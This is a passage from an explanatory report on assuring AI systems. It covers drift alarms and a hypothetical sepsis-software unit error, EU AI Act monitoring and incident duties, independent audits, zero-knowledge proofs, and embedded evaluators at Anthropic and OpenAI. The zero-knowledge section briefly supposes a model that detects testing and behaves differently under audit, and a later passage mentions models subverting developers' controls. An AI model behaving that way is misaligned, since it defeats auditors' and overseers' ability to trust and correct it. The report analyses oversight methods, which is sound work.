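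A limit based on harm would be easier to defend. The hospital could reweight its old test records to match the new lactate shares, estimate how many more cases the alert would miss, and set the alarm at the population stability index (PSI) where that number becomes unacceptable.

The population stability index (PSI) can't identify the cause of a change, whatever limit is set. More high lactate results may mean sicker patients, or a new analyser that reads high. The first might require more nurses and the second a recalibration, so somebody has to ask the laboratory which has happened.

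### One incident from alarm to corrective action

At 22:00 on a Tuesday, the hospital's IT staff install version 5.1 of the sepsis software. The new version mistakenly divides every lactate result by nine to convert it from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, although the laboratory already reports lactate in millimoles per litre. The software therefore turns a worrying result of 4.5 into a reassuring 0.5. The feed is working and the results are current, so none of the warnings about lost or old data appears.

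*From AI Regulation to Resilience Practice* (Strelczuk, 2026), an article for business continuity managers, describes this kind of failure, in which an AI system stays available while its output degrades. Organisations therefore need thresholds that separate normal variation from an incident. In this invented case, the hospital and provider have since filled the gaps in their responsibility table, and everyone mentioned below knows their duty.

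| Step | Who must act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, Wednesday 06:00 | Hospital's head of clinical IT | Sees from the daily drift check that every lactate value is in the lowest band, confirms with the laboratory that its own results look normal, and calls the duty manager |
| Fallback, 06:20 | Duty manager | Suspends scoring and tells every ward to check patients by hand |
| Patient review, 06:30 | Lead sepsis clinician | Sends doctors to the patients scored overnight, starting with those whose original lactate was high |
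| Rollback, 08:00 | Provider's release manager and hospital IT staff | Save a copy of version 5.1 and its logs, restore version 5.0 and run it on results with known scores |
| Restart, 09:30 | Lead sepsis clinician and duty manager | Approve the test scores and resume scoring |
| Root cause, by Friday | Provider's release manager | Traces the fault and finds out which other hospitals have version 5.1 |
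| Report | Hospital, then provider | The hospital informs the provider immediately, and the provider reports to the authority |
| Corrective action | Provider's release manager and head of clinical IT | Correct the software, test it with this hospital's units and add a faster alarm |
| Follow-up, after three months | Hospital's internal auditor | Checks that the new test and alarm exist and work |

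The system produced about 48 scores overnight. When the provider recalculates them with version 5.0, it finds that three patients needed an alert and never got one. Doctors had already treated two of them. The third received antibiotics five hours late and dies on Thursday. The provider can reconstruct this only because the log preserved both the original laboratory values and the converted ones.

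The alarm nearly failed too. The PSI is infinite when a bin is empty, and two of the three bins were empty that night. A monitoring program that skips infinite values as calculation errors would not have raised the alarm.

Rollback works only if the old version is still compatible with the data and systems around it. If the laboratory had changed its units on the same night, version 5.0 would have failed as well, and the wards would have had to work by hand. Rollback also depends on the provider, and Strelczuk warns that a recovery target that was realistic for a hospital's own software may not be realistic when recovery relies on an outside company. The contract should therefore give the hospital a phone number that the provider answers outside office hours.

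A programmer chose the wrong unit, as the release team first explained. The new version still passed every test because the provider's test records came from another hospital, which does report in milligrams per decilitre. Correcting only the line of code would leave the tests unchanged, so they could miss the same kind of error in the next release.

Published guidance on this stage is less developed than guidance on testing. *Managing failures of machine learned elements*, from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, sets the objective of effectively mitigating failures of components in operation, but its practical guidance consists only of the words "To be determined."

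### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies (SpringLex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024). Waiting for complaints is not enough. Much of the data belongs to deployers, so the sepsis provider needs an agreement with the hospital about confirmed diagnoses.

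The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The original Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. Until then, providers have to choose their own measures. A reasonable plan for the sepsis system would track the alert rate, the distribution of each input and the share of confirmed cases that the alert caught.

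Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Once the provider has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, it must report the incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. The deadlines range from two to 15 days. The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is why the hospital saved a copy of version 5.1 before the rollback.

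The provider would, however, report the patient's death under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which allows at most ten days, because paragraph 10 of *Article 73* limits AI Act reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental-rights duties. It would also have to report under the AI Act if, for example, the system had missed sepsis more often in one ethnic group in breach of discrimination law. One failure could therefore require two reports, so the hospital's log should record ward and patient group as well as scores.

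It is unclear whether these duties already apply to such devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats Articles 72 and 73 as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation gives some support to this reading, because it postpones parts of Chapter III and both articles are in Chapter IX. But the postponed parts include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply to medical devices in August 2028, it is hard to see which devices the two articles could cover.

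### Changes agreed in advance

Monitoring is of little use if the provider can't act on the results. When a change to a medical device requires a new application to the regulator, a provider may prefer to leave a slowly worsening model in place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets the provider make the changes described in the plan without a new application. Congress explicitly authorised such plans in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

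The provider submits the plan with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises both, the provider can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method and the device keeps its intended use. The plan has three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes. A modification protocol sets out how the provider will gather data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

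A plan for the sepsis model could contain the following:

- **Modifications:** retraining up to twice a year on the same 12 inputs. Adding doctors' notes as an input, or scoring children, would need a new application.
- **Protocol:** a test on 400 confirmed sepsis cases that the provider kept out of training. The lower 95% confidence limit for the share caught must be at least 75%. The new version then runs unseen beside the old one for two weeks, and the old version stays ready for a rollback.
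- **Impact assessment:** retraining could improve the overall result while making it worse for a small group, so the protocol sets a separate limit for each main patient group.

The plan should state the number of cases because it affects whether a model passes. A model that catches 80% of cases passes with 400 cases, where its lower limit is about 76%, but fails with 100, where the limit is about 72%. This hospital would need eight weeks to collect 400 cases.

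Such a plan is stronger evidence than an ordinary update file because the provider commits to the pass mark before seeing the result. The provider could still have released version 5.1 under a valid plan if the protocol tested the model but not the software that converts units. Plans also need a fixed minimum for performance, because if each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without breaking a rule.

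The AI Act allows something similar. CEN repeats the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. A planned retraining can therefore fall outside the definition. The draft also requires logs to help identify substantial modifications, so an authority could compare the changes the provider made with those it had planned.

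### Late outcomes, false alarms, privacy and cost

Critics of monitoring point out that the best evidence arrives after the harm. Searching for it sooner takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a sepsis model triggers alerts for 200 of each week's 1,000 patients and misses ten cases among the other 800. A doctor who reviews those 800 records at random, at 20 minutes each, will spend on average about 27 hours for every missed case found.

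Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*. Their method estimates performance without labels, tracks how uncertain the estimate is, and selects cases to label, within a limited budget, to make the estimate reliable again. It outperformed existing methods in their experiments on gradual change. It isn't meant for a sudden fault like the unit error, which a simple check on the inputs can catch without labels.

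Frequent checks cause a second problem, alarm fatigue. If the hospital tests each of the 12 inputs every day with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the tests are independent, at least one false alarm will occur on 46% of days, and staff will soon stop looking. It is better to reserve urgent alarms for patterns that rarely occur by chance. Half of all lactate results normally fall in the lowest band, so the chance that 12 in a row do so is 1 in 4,096. A check on the latest 12 results every two hours would raise a false alarm about once a year, and would have caught the unit error after about 12 scores instead of 48. Slow changes can wait for a monthly report. An auditor can look for fatigue in the alarm log, where a long run of alarms closed within seconds suggests that staff don't read them.

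Privacy is harder to reconcile with good records, because the log that best explains a death contains a patient's health data and a nurse's name. The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to identify their privacy requirements and protect logged information according to each user's purpose. The provider's log can identify each score by number alone, while the hospital keeps the list that links those numbers to patients. Staff have less protection. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that record-keeping can itself have good or bad effects that organisations need to manage. A nurse who knows that every dismissed alert stays on file may start calling a doctor for every alert, which is safer for the nurse but could delay the doctor in reaching a seriously ill patient.

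The cost of storage depends on the system. At 20 kilobytes a score, the hospital would fill about one gigabyte a year. A payment system that checks 10,000 transactions a second would fill 17 terabytes a day, so its provider would have to log selectively. The hospital's main expense is staff, since someone has to answer the alarm at any hour. Strelczuk recommends extending existing continuity arrangements instead of building new ones for AI, and the hospital could add the drift alarm to the duties of whoever is already on call for the laboratory's computers. If nobody is available at weekends, the software could suspend scoring automatically and send the wards an alert to check patients by hand. This would cause one unnecessary stoppage every few years.

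## Assurance through independent audit

The provider wrote the report on version 5.1, the release that turned worrying lactate results into reassuring ones. Its staff chose which logs to analyse, identified the root cause and sent the hospital a summary. The summary may be entirely right, but the dead patient's family has no independent evidence of that. The hospital has little reason to press for more, since its own staff installed the release at ten at night.

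People who prioritise independent audit argue that nobody can hold an organisation to account using only evidence that the organisation itself selects, judges and publishes. Selective reporting can mislead even when every statement is true. Suppose the alert catches 80% of sepsis cases on each of ten wards, and the hospital has 50 confirmed cases from each. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the highest of the ten will average about 88%. A hospital that publishes only its best ward's accurate result will therefore overstate the alert's performance by about eight percentage points on average.

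The other kinds of evidence have the same weakness, because the provider writes the assurance case, sets the limits for its own tests and decides what its logs record. Readers have a reason to believe this evidence if an independent auditor can review and challenge those choices.

### From internal to external audit

Companies had detailed methods for auditing themselves before outsiders had methods for auditing them. In 2020 Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a process in which an internal team examines a system before release. It has five stages:

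- **Scoping:** the team reviews the intended use and its likely social effects against the company's stated principles.
- **Mapping:** it identifies the people who build the system and those it affects, interviews staff and starts a list of possible failures.
- **Artefact collection:** it gathers documents, including descriptions of the training data and the model's measured performance.
- **Testing:** it tries to make the system fail and ranks the risks by likelihood and severity.
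- **Reflection:** it compares the results with the principles, agrees a plan to reduce the risks and files a summary report.

Internal auditors can read source code and early drafts, and raise problems while the design is still easy to change. But their employer can overrule them and need not publish their findings. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) classes their work as self-assessment rather than external audit, and does the same for outside contractors who work without robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

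Journalists and campaigners sometimes test a system without its owner's cooperation. They can expose a fault and embarrass a company into fixing it, but they can't examine the company's records. Lam and colleagues therefore don't count these tests as audits, and propose a method that combines an outsider's independence with formal access.

### The criterion audit

A criterion audit is an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other set of norms. The criteria and at least part of the result must be public, and trained and accredited auditors must apply the criteria. Lam and colleagues developed the method at BABL AI, a company that sells such audits, so they know the practical problems but also have a commercial interest in the method.

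Lam and colleagues start by turning the law or standard into criteria that must all be met, each specific enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion. In their example, based on New York City's law on hiring software, three criteria concern governance. The organisation must have a party accountable for the risk, define that party's duties clearly, and show that the party has carried them out. A sub-criterion requires the party to have influence over changes to the product. The law requires none of this, so an organisation could comply with its text and still fail the audit. Lam and colleagues defend the addition by arguing that a calculation is hard to trust when nobody was responsible for doing it well.

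The governance criteria need little change to apply to the sepsis alert's threshold. In this hypothetical audit, the hospital names its lead sepsis clinician as the accountable party.

| Step | What the auditor does | What happens at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Learns how the system works, through a questionnaire or interviews | The auditor finds that the threshold is a local setting, not the provider's |
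| Documents | Requests evidence for each criterion and forms an initial opinion | The hospital submits the signed decision, a job description and minutes of a review; all three criteria appear to be met |
| Verification | Checks that the evidence is true | The clinician tries to repeat the calculation behind the threshold and can't, because the analyst who did it has left |
| Report | Publishes a result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion | The auditor finds that the clinician signed the decision but did not carry out the duty to review it |
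| Certification | Records whether the system passed | The system fails |

The hospital would have passed an audit that checked only its documents. The verification methods that Lam and colleagues suggest include watching somebody repeat a calculation and searching official communication logs. Before publication, the hospital may correct factual errors and point out important omissions, but it can't rewrite the audit opinion.

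Auditors can run tests themselves or examine tests that the organisation has run. Lam and colleagues prefer that auditors examine existing tests, partly because this is cheaper and partly because auditors are poor judges of their own testing. The second reason is weak for resilience. An auditor who only read the file on the provider's first ten disconnections could have found every result accurate and still missed the backlog that longer faults cause. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping, and they allow a mixture. For the hospital, the auditor could sensibly check the provider's file and then run a few faults of the auditor's choosing on the day.

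### What each level of access can answer

An auditor's findings depend on what the organisation lets the auditor see. The table sorts the main questions about the sepsis system by the access an auditor needs to answer them.

| Access | Accountability | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does anyone answer a complaint about a score? | Does the score respond sensibly to missing, wrong or extreme values? |
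| Documents and staff | Who approved version 5.1, and can they justify it? | Which faults did the provider test, and what fallback exists? |
| Logs | Who saw the score, and what did they do next? | How long did detection and recovery take in real failures? |
| Model internals | Is the model on the ward the one the provider approved? | Which small changes to the inputs do most damage, and why? |

An auditor can learn a lot about a model's resilience from its outputs. An auditor who raised an invented patient's lactate from 1 to 4.5 and saw the score barely move would have caught the unit error within minutes, but could not have learned from the outputs who allowed the release.

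Documents and interviews fill that gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had this kind of access when it reviewed part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Staff can still misremember or rehearse their answers, so an auditor also needs logs.

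Access to internals means access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its code and its training data. An auditor who has the weights can run stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent. The auditor still needs the other kinds of access, because the fault in version 5.1 lay outside the model file.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case for the most advanced models. Outsiders have usually tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo points out that a model can do harm before then, while its developer is using it internally, and that many risks depend on the developer's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would gain from wider access, but the hospital's experience supports its point about monitors and procedures.

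### Zero-knowledge proofs

Providers are most reluctant to hand over model internals, which the zero-knowledge proofs that Scaramuzza and colleagues propose would keep secret. The provider rewrites the computation as a sequence of additions and multiplications, called a circuit, and proves that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y

Here C is the circuit, x is the public input and y is the public output. For one sepsis score, the secret input w could hold the model's weights and the patient's 12 values, and y is the score. The public input x could hold two digital fingerprints, one of the approved model and one of the logged patient data. The equation holds only if the secret weights and values match those fingerprints, and the auditor can verify the proof without seeing the weights or values. Neural networks also contain steps that are not additions or multiplications, such as replacing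 negative numbers with zero. For these steps, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table of permitted pairs.

After the patient's death, the provider could use such a proof to show that version 5.1 produced the logged score from the logged values. If the fingerprints dated from before the dispute, this would rule out that somebody had altered the score afterwards. Other proofs can verify a model's accuracy or fairness on a set of test data.

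Proving every score takes a lot of computing. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for audits on demand, and describe a cheaper method by Guo and colleagues for continuous use. It proves a random sample of outputs and ties the rest to a record that the provider can't change later. Suppose a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 50 of the week's 1,000 scores. If each score had a 1% chance of selection, the probability of catching at least one substitution would be

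1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

At a 5% sampling rate, it would be about 92%.

Even a valid proof leaves most of the auditor's questions unanswered. The provider could have produced valid proofs for all 48 scores from the night of the unit error, because the approved model correctly processed the values it received. Adding the conversion software to the circuit would have proved only that the software divided by nine, as its code specified. No such proof can establish that the test records suit this hospital, that catching 80% of cases is good enough, or that anyone is accountable for the threshold.

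Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of software that behaves differently under audit. Zero-knowledge proofs would expose a company that showed auditors one model and ran another. But Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, and that software detected when it was being tested. A zero-knowledge proof would not expose a model that did the same, so an auditor would still have to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

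### Who pays, picks, publishes and vetoes

Lam and colleagues accept two forms of independence. Either the auditor has no contract with the organisation it audits, or the organisation pays for the audit under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Financial auditing normally takes the second form. Possible safeguards include banning auditors from selling other services to the same client, making them legally liable for false assurance, and letting a government choose them.

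AI laboratories are now negotiating their own arrangements. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. It also stated that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the six METR evaluators can publish without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

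A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms for its six-week pilot, which starts in December. The table compares them with the terms of an 11-week study in which METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The redaction terms come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the payment terms from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

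| Question | METR's study of Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Anthropic paid no fee but supplied free use of its models | OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who picks the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team |
| Who publishes? | METR | Transluce, but it may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
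| What can the company remove? | Any non-public information | It can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What can the assessor disclose about that? | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on the missing material | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Auditing without a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but few organisations can do it for long. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for a separate evaluation, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. If funding were pooled, a developer could not punish a harsh report by cancelling the next contract.

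Both companies would still select their own reviewers, a practice that concerns experts, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI has good reason to screen visitors for security risks, but it could use the same power to keep out a known critic. Personal ties are harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant in that position would probably have to step aside. METR's openness about these ties lets readers take them into account but doesn't weaken them.

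Redaction can have much the same effect as a veto. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning behind its conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lam and colleagues borrow the phrase "regress of mistrust" from the accounting scholar Michael Power for this situation, in which the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company.

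There is some evidence that METR deserves that trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was a mild public disagreement on a point of substance. Nobody yet knows what would happen if an embedded evaluator wanted to report that a model was dangerous.

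Apollo's terms at OpenAI partly address that possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A term more troubling for accountability bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, and Apollo couldn't confirm this independently, OpenAI would control whether the public heard about it, though Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined to attest.

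Access is also narrower than promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee.

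Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the October terms, announced a month after that criticism, don't resolve the objection. METR can make a company explain itself in public, but any further consequence depends on what readers of the report do.

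### Secrets, security and scarce auditors

Companies object that an auditor could carry their methods to a competitor. Reuters reports that the laboratories have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Most secrets would be protected if auditors read sensitive material on site and published only their conclusions. Hard cases would remain because, as one of Reuters' sources points out, the information a company most wants to protect can be what shows how risky a model is. Somebody other than the company should decide those cases, which could be a court, a regulator, or a board committee if it were truly independent of management.

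Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and treated both incidents as near-misses. Anthropic addresses this risk by giving METR's team company equipment and office space, so that the data does not have to leave the company. The hospital could do the same, and replace patients' names with numbers. The auditor would then have to rely on the organisation's own computers, so it should bring some test cases prepared elsewhere.

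The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. Lam and colleagues want auditors who know both the technical subject and standard audit procedure, and training that combines the two has only begun to appear. METR's study of a single question at Anthropic required the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even they lacked unrestricted access to internal systems.

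Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that more auditors would be enough. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring it, so auditors have little to check against. Apollo has partly addressed this by naming four claims it will assess at OpenAI, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls, but it hasn't said what evidence would count as a pass. Until somebody does, reports from embedded evaluators are expert judgements, and readers should give them less weight than an audit opinion based on fixed criteria.

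Cotra's objection is much weaker at the hospital, where an auditor can check whether a warning appears within five minutes or whether a named clinician can defend a threshold. An audit team there could also ease the shortage by borrowing a laboratory technician from another hospital for two days.

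## What laws and regulators require

Few laws would require the hospital to commission such an audit. Providers and deployers mostly produce the evidence that someone with power over them asks for, so which of the five kinds they produce depends partly on the law. A statute with fines, such as the EU AI Act, binds everyone it covers. Supervisors also issue guidance on what they consider sound practice, and the firms they supervise have reasons to follow it even when it carries no penalty. A framework or pledge applies only to those who adopt it, and they can drop it.

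| Regime | Whom it covers | Force | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Law, with fines; main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Procedures, tests and monitoring, plus outside assessment for some systems |
| UK assurance roadmap | Firms that sell assurance | Policy paper | Independent assurance of any kind |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Any company that wants to test a system | Voluntary | Tests and process checks |
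| US banking guidance, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance, expressly not enforceable | Tests, monitoring and expert challenge |
| NIST's AI framework | Any organisation | Voluntary | Procedures, measurement and monitoring |
| White House Accord | Six AI companies | Voluntary pledge | Internal controls, external audit and board review |

None of these regimes requires an assurance case, although a provider could include one in the documents it keeps for any of them.

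### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

A system can count as high-risk under the AI Act because of its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and rating people for credit. A system can also count as high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside assessment under EU product law, or a safety component of one. The sepsis model is medical software, so it comes under the Act by this second route.

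The EU narrowed the second route in July 2026 with an amending regulation, which treats a component as serving a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that schedules a lift to save electricity is therefore not a safety component merely because lifts are regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a system without that intended purpose still qualifies if its failure would endanger people's health and safety.

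The Act's duties fall under four of the five kinds of evidence, and most of them rest on the provider.

| Kind of evidence | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Risk management (Article 9), data governance (Article 10), quality management (Article 17) | Give oversight to competent, trained staff (Article 26) |
| Structured argument | None in that form, though the technical documentation must demonstrate compliance (Article 11) | None |
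| Tests | Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance (Article 9); declare the system's accuracy in its instructions (Articles 13 and 15) | None |
| Monitoring | Logs (Article 12), monitoring after release (Article 72), incident reports (Article 73) | Monitor the system, keep logs and tell the provider about risks (Article 26) |
| Independent audit | Outside assessment for some systems (Article 43) | None |

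A provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. Authorities can also take a system off the market. These penalties apply to the organisation, as does the loss of a certificate.

The amending regulation lets all small and medium-sized firms use simplified quality management, which the original Act reserved for firms with fewer than ten staff. Orrick reports that companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets will also get simpler documentation templates and more proportionate expectations on quality management. These concessions are a sensible way to reduce costs, but a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do. A firm of 30 people could sell sepsis software to 50 hospitals, though it would still have to meet the requirements for the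 system itself, including testing.

If a product meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on products with digital elements, it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The provider still needs separate evidence of accuracy and robustness.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment

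For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, such as software for sorting CVs, the EU AI Act lets providers assess their own systems before sale, without outside review. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. An authority may later ask for the documentation, and the provider must then justify its declaration.

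The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Providers can assess their own systems only if they fully apply harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Otherwise they must have a notified body assess them.

Systems in regulated products follow the procedure in the law for that product. For the sepsis model, this normally means assessment by a notified body, as for other medical software of similar risk. The amending regulation states that high-risk status alone doesn't require this. If a product law lets manufacturers choose a procedure based on harmonised standards, they keep that choice when the product contains high-risk AI. That choice is of little use until standards for the system itself are available alongside EN 18286.

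Providers also make the first decision about whether the duties apply to them. A company may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use appears on the high-risk list. It must document that conclusion before it sells the system, register the system publicly and show the assessment to a national authority on request. The 2026 amendments shorten the registration form but keep the register, a modest safeguard that gives journalists and campaigners a list of companies to question.

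Outside assessment requires enough assessors, so the amending regulation aims to speed up their appointment with a single application and a joint procedure for bodies that want to work under both the AI Act and a product law. It also lets notified bodies already approved under product laws assess high-risk AI, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in regulated products begin. A body that relied on the temporary permission and postponed its full application could then be unable to assess AI systems when manufacturers most need it to.

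The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer or by a company in the same group. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. The Commission is also responsible for any outside assessment such a system needs before sale. In those cases, the Commission will both approve a system and later decide whether that system broke the law, which gives it an interest in defending its first decision.

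### Why the dates moved

The original Act would have applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. The EU postponed both dates. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
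| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content by generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems outside regulated products |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for public authorities |

The transparency duties kept their date, as another law firm, Cobalt, points out, so the delay does not suspend the whole Act.

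The regulation gives two main causes. Standards bodies were late with the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance, and member states were late in setting up supervisory authorities and arrangements for outside assessment. These delays made compliance more burdensome than the EU had expected. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) states a similar purpose, to have the necessary standards and support in place first. Parliament adopted the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

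The lack of assessors is the stronger reason. A manufacturer that needs a notified body can't lawfully sell without one, however good its product. Late standards don't prevent sales in the same way, because the Act lets providers prove compliance by other means. But in August 2026 providers would have had no harmonised standard to rely on, because the Official Journal didn't cite EN 18286 until October. Each would have had to decide what level of robustness was adequate and hope that the authority agreed. Large companies can more easily pay lawyers and engineers to justify that decision than small ones can.

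The delay also affects which systems the Act will cover. Orrick explains that a stand-alone high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. If two companies sell similar CV-sorting software, one from November 2027 and the other from January 2028, only the second must meet the new requirements. The first can keep selling an unchanged product without a conformity assessment, and the delay gives its customers 16 more months to buy such systems.

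That advantage will be harder for the first company to keep if its model needs regular retraining. The company never carried out a conformity assessment, so it has no list of planned changes. A retraining that affects compliance could arguably bring the whole system under the Act, so the company may prefer not to retrain a drifting model.

### Britain's attempt to build a market

British policy has tried to make independent assurance easier to buy rather than compulsory. The main document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and estimates that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projects over £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the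 figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

Independent assurance firms make up a fairly small part of this market. According to the roadmap, they face problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation. A hospital that wants an outside opinion on its sepsis alert can't easily tell whether an assessor is competent. The alert's provider may refuse to share its test records, and assessors need better tools as the systems change.

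The department first proposed a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics for the profession, a skills framework and guidance on the information assessors need. These would lay the groundwork for certifying or registering individual practitioners. The government launched the consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The department also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

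These measures address the shortage of qualified auditors more directly than the AI Act does. The plan is weaker on demand because it doesn't require providers to hire an assessor or open their files to one, and the providers with the worst records have the least reason to volunteer. A code of ethics might stop an assessor from overstating a finding, but it won't determine how many times a laboratory feed must be disconnected for a test to be adequate.

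It is unclear whether the policy will outlast the government that made it. The official website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. The label does not mean the roadmap has been withdrawn, but the next government has to decide whether to pay for the rest of it.

Some British sector rules already go further. In England, two health service standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that deploys it to each produce a clinical safety case. An English hospital using the sepsis system would therefore need its own structured argument about how the software could harm patients and what the hospital has done to prevent that. Few other rules for AI make assurance cases such a firm requirement.

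### Singapore's tests and financial guidance

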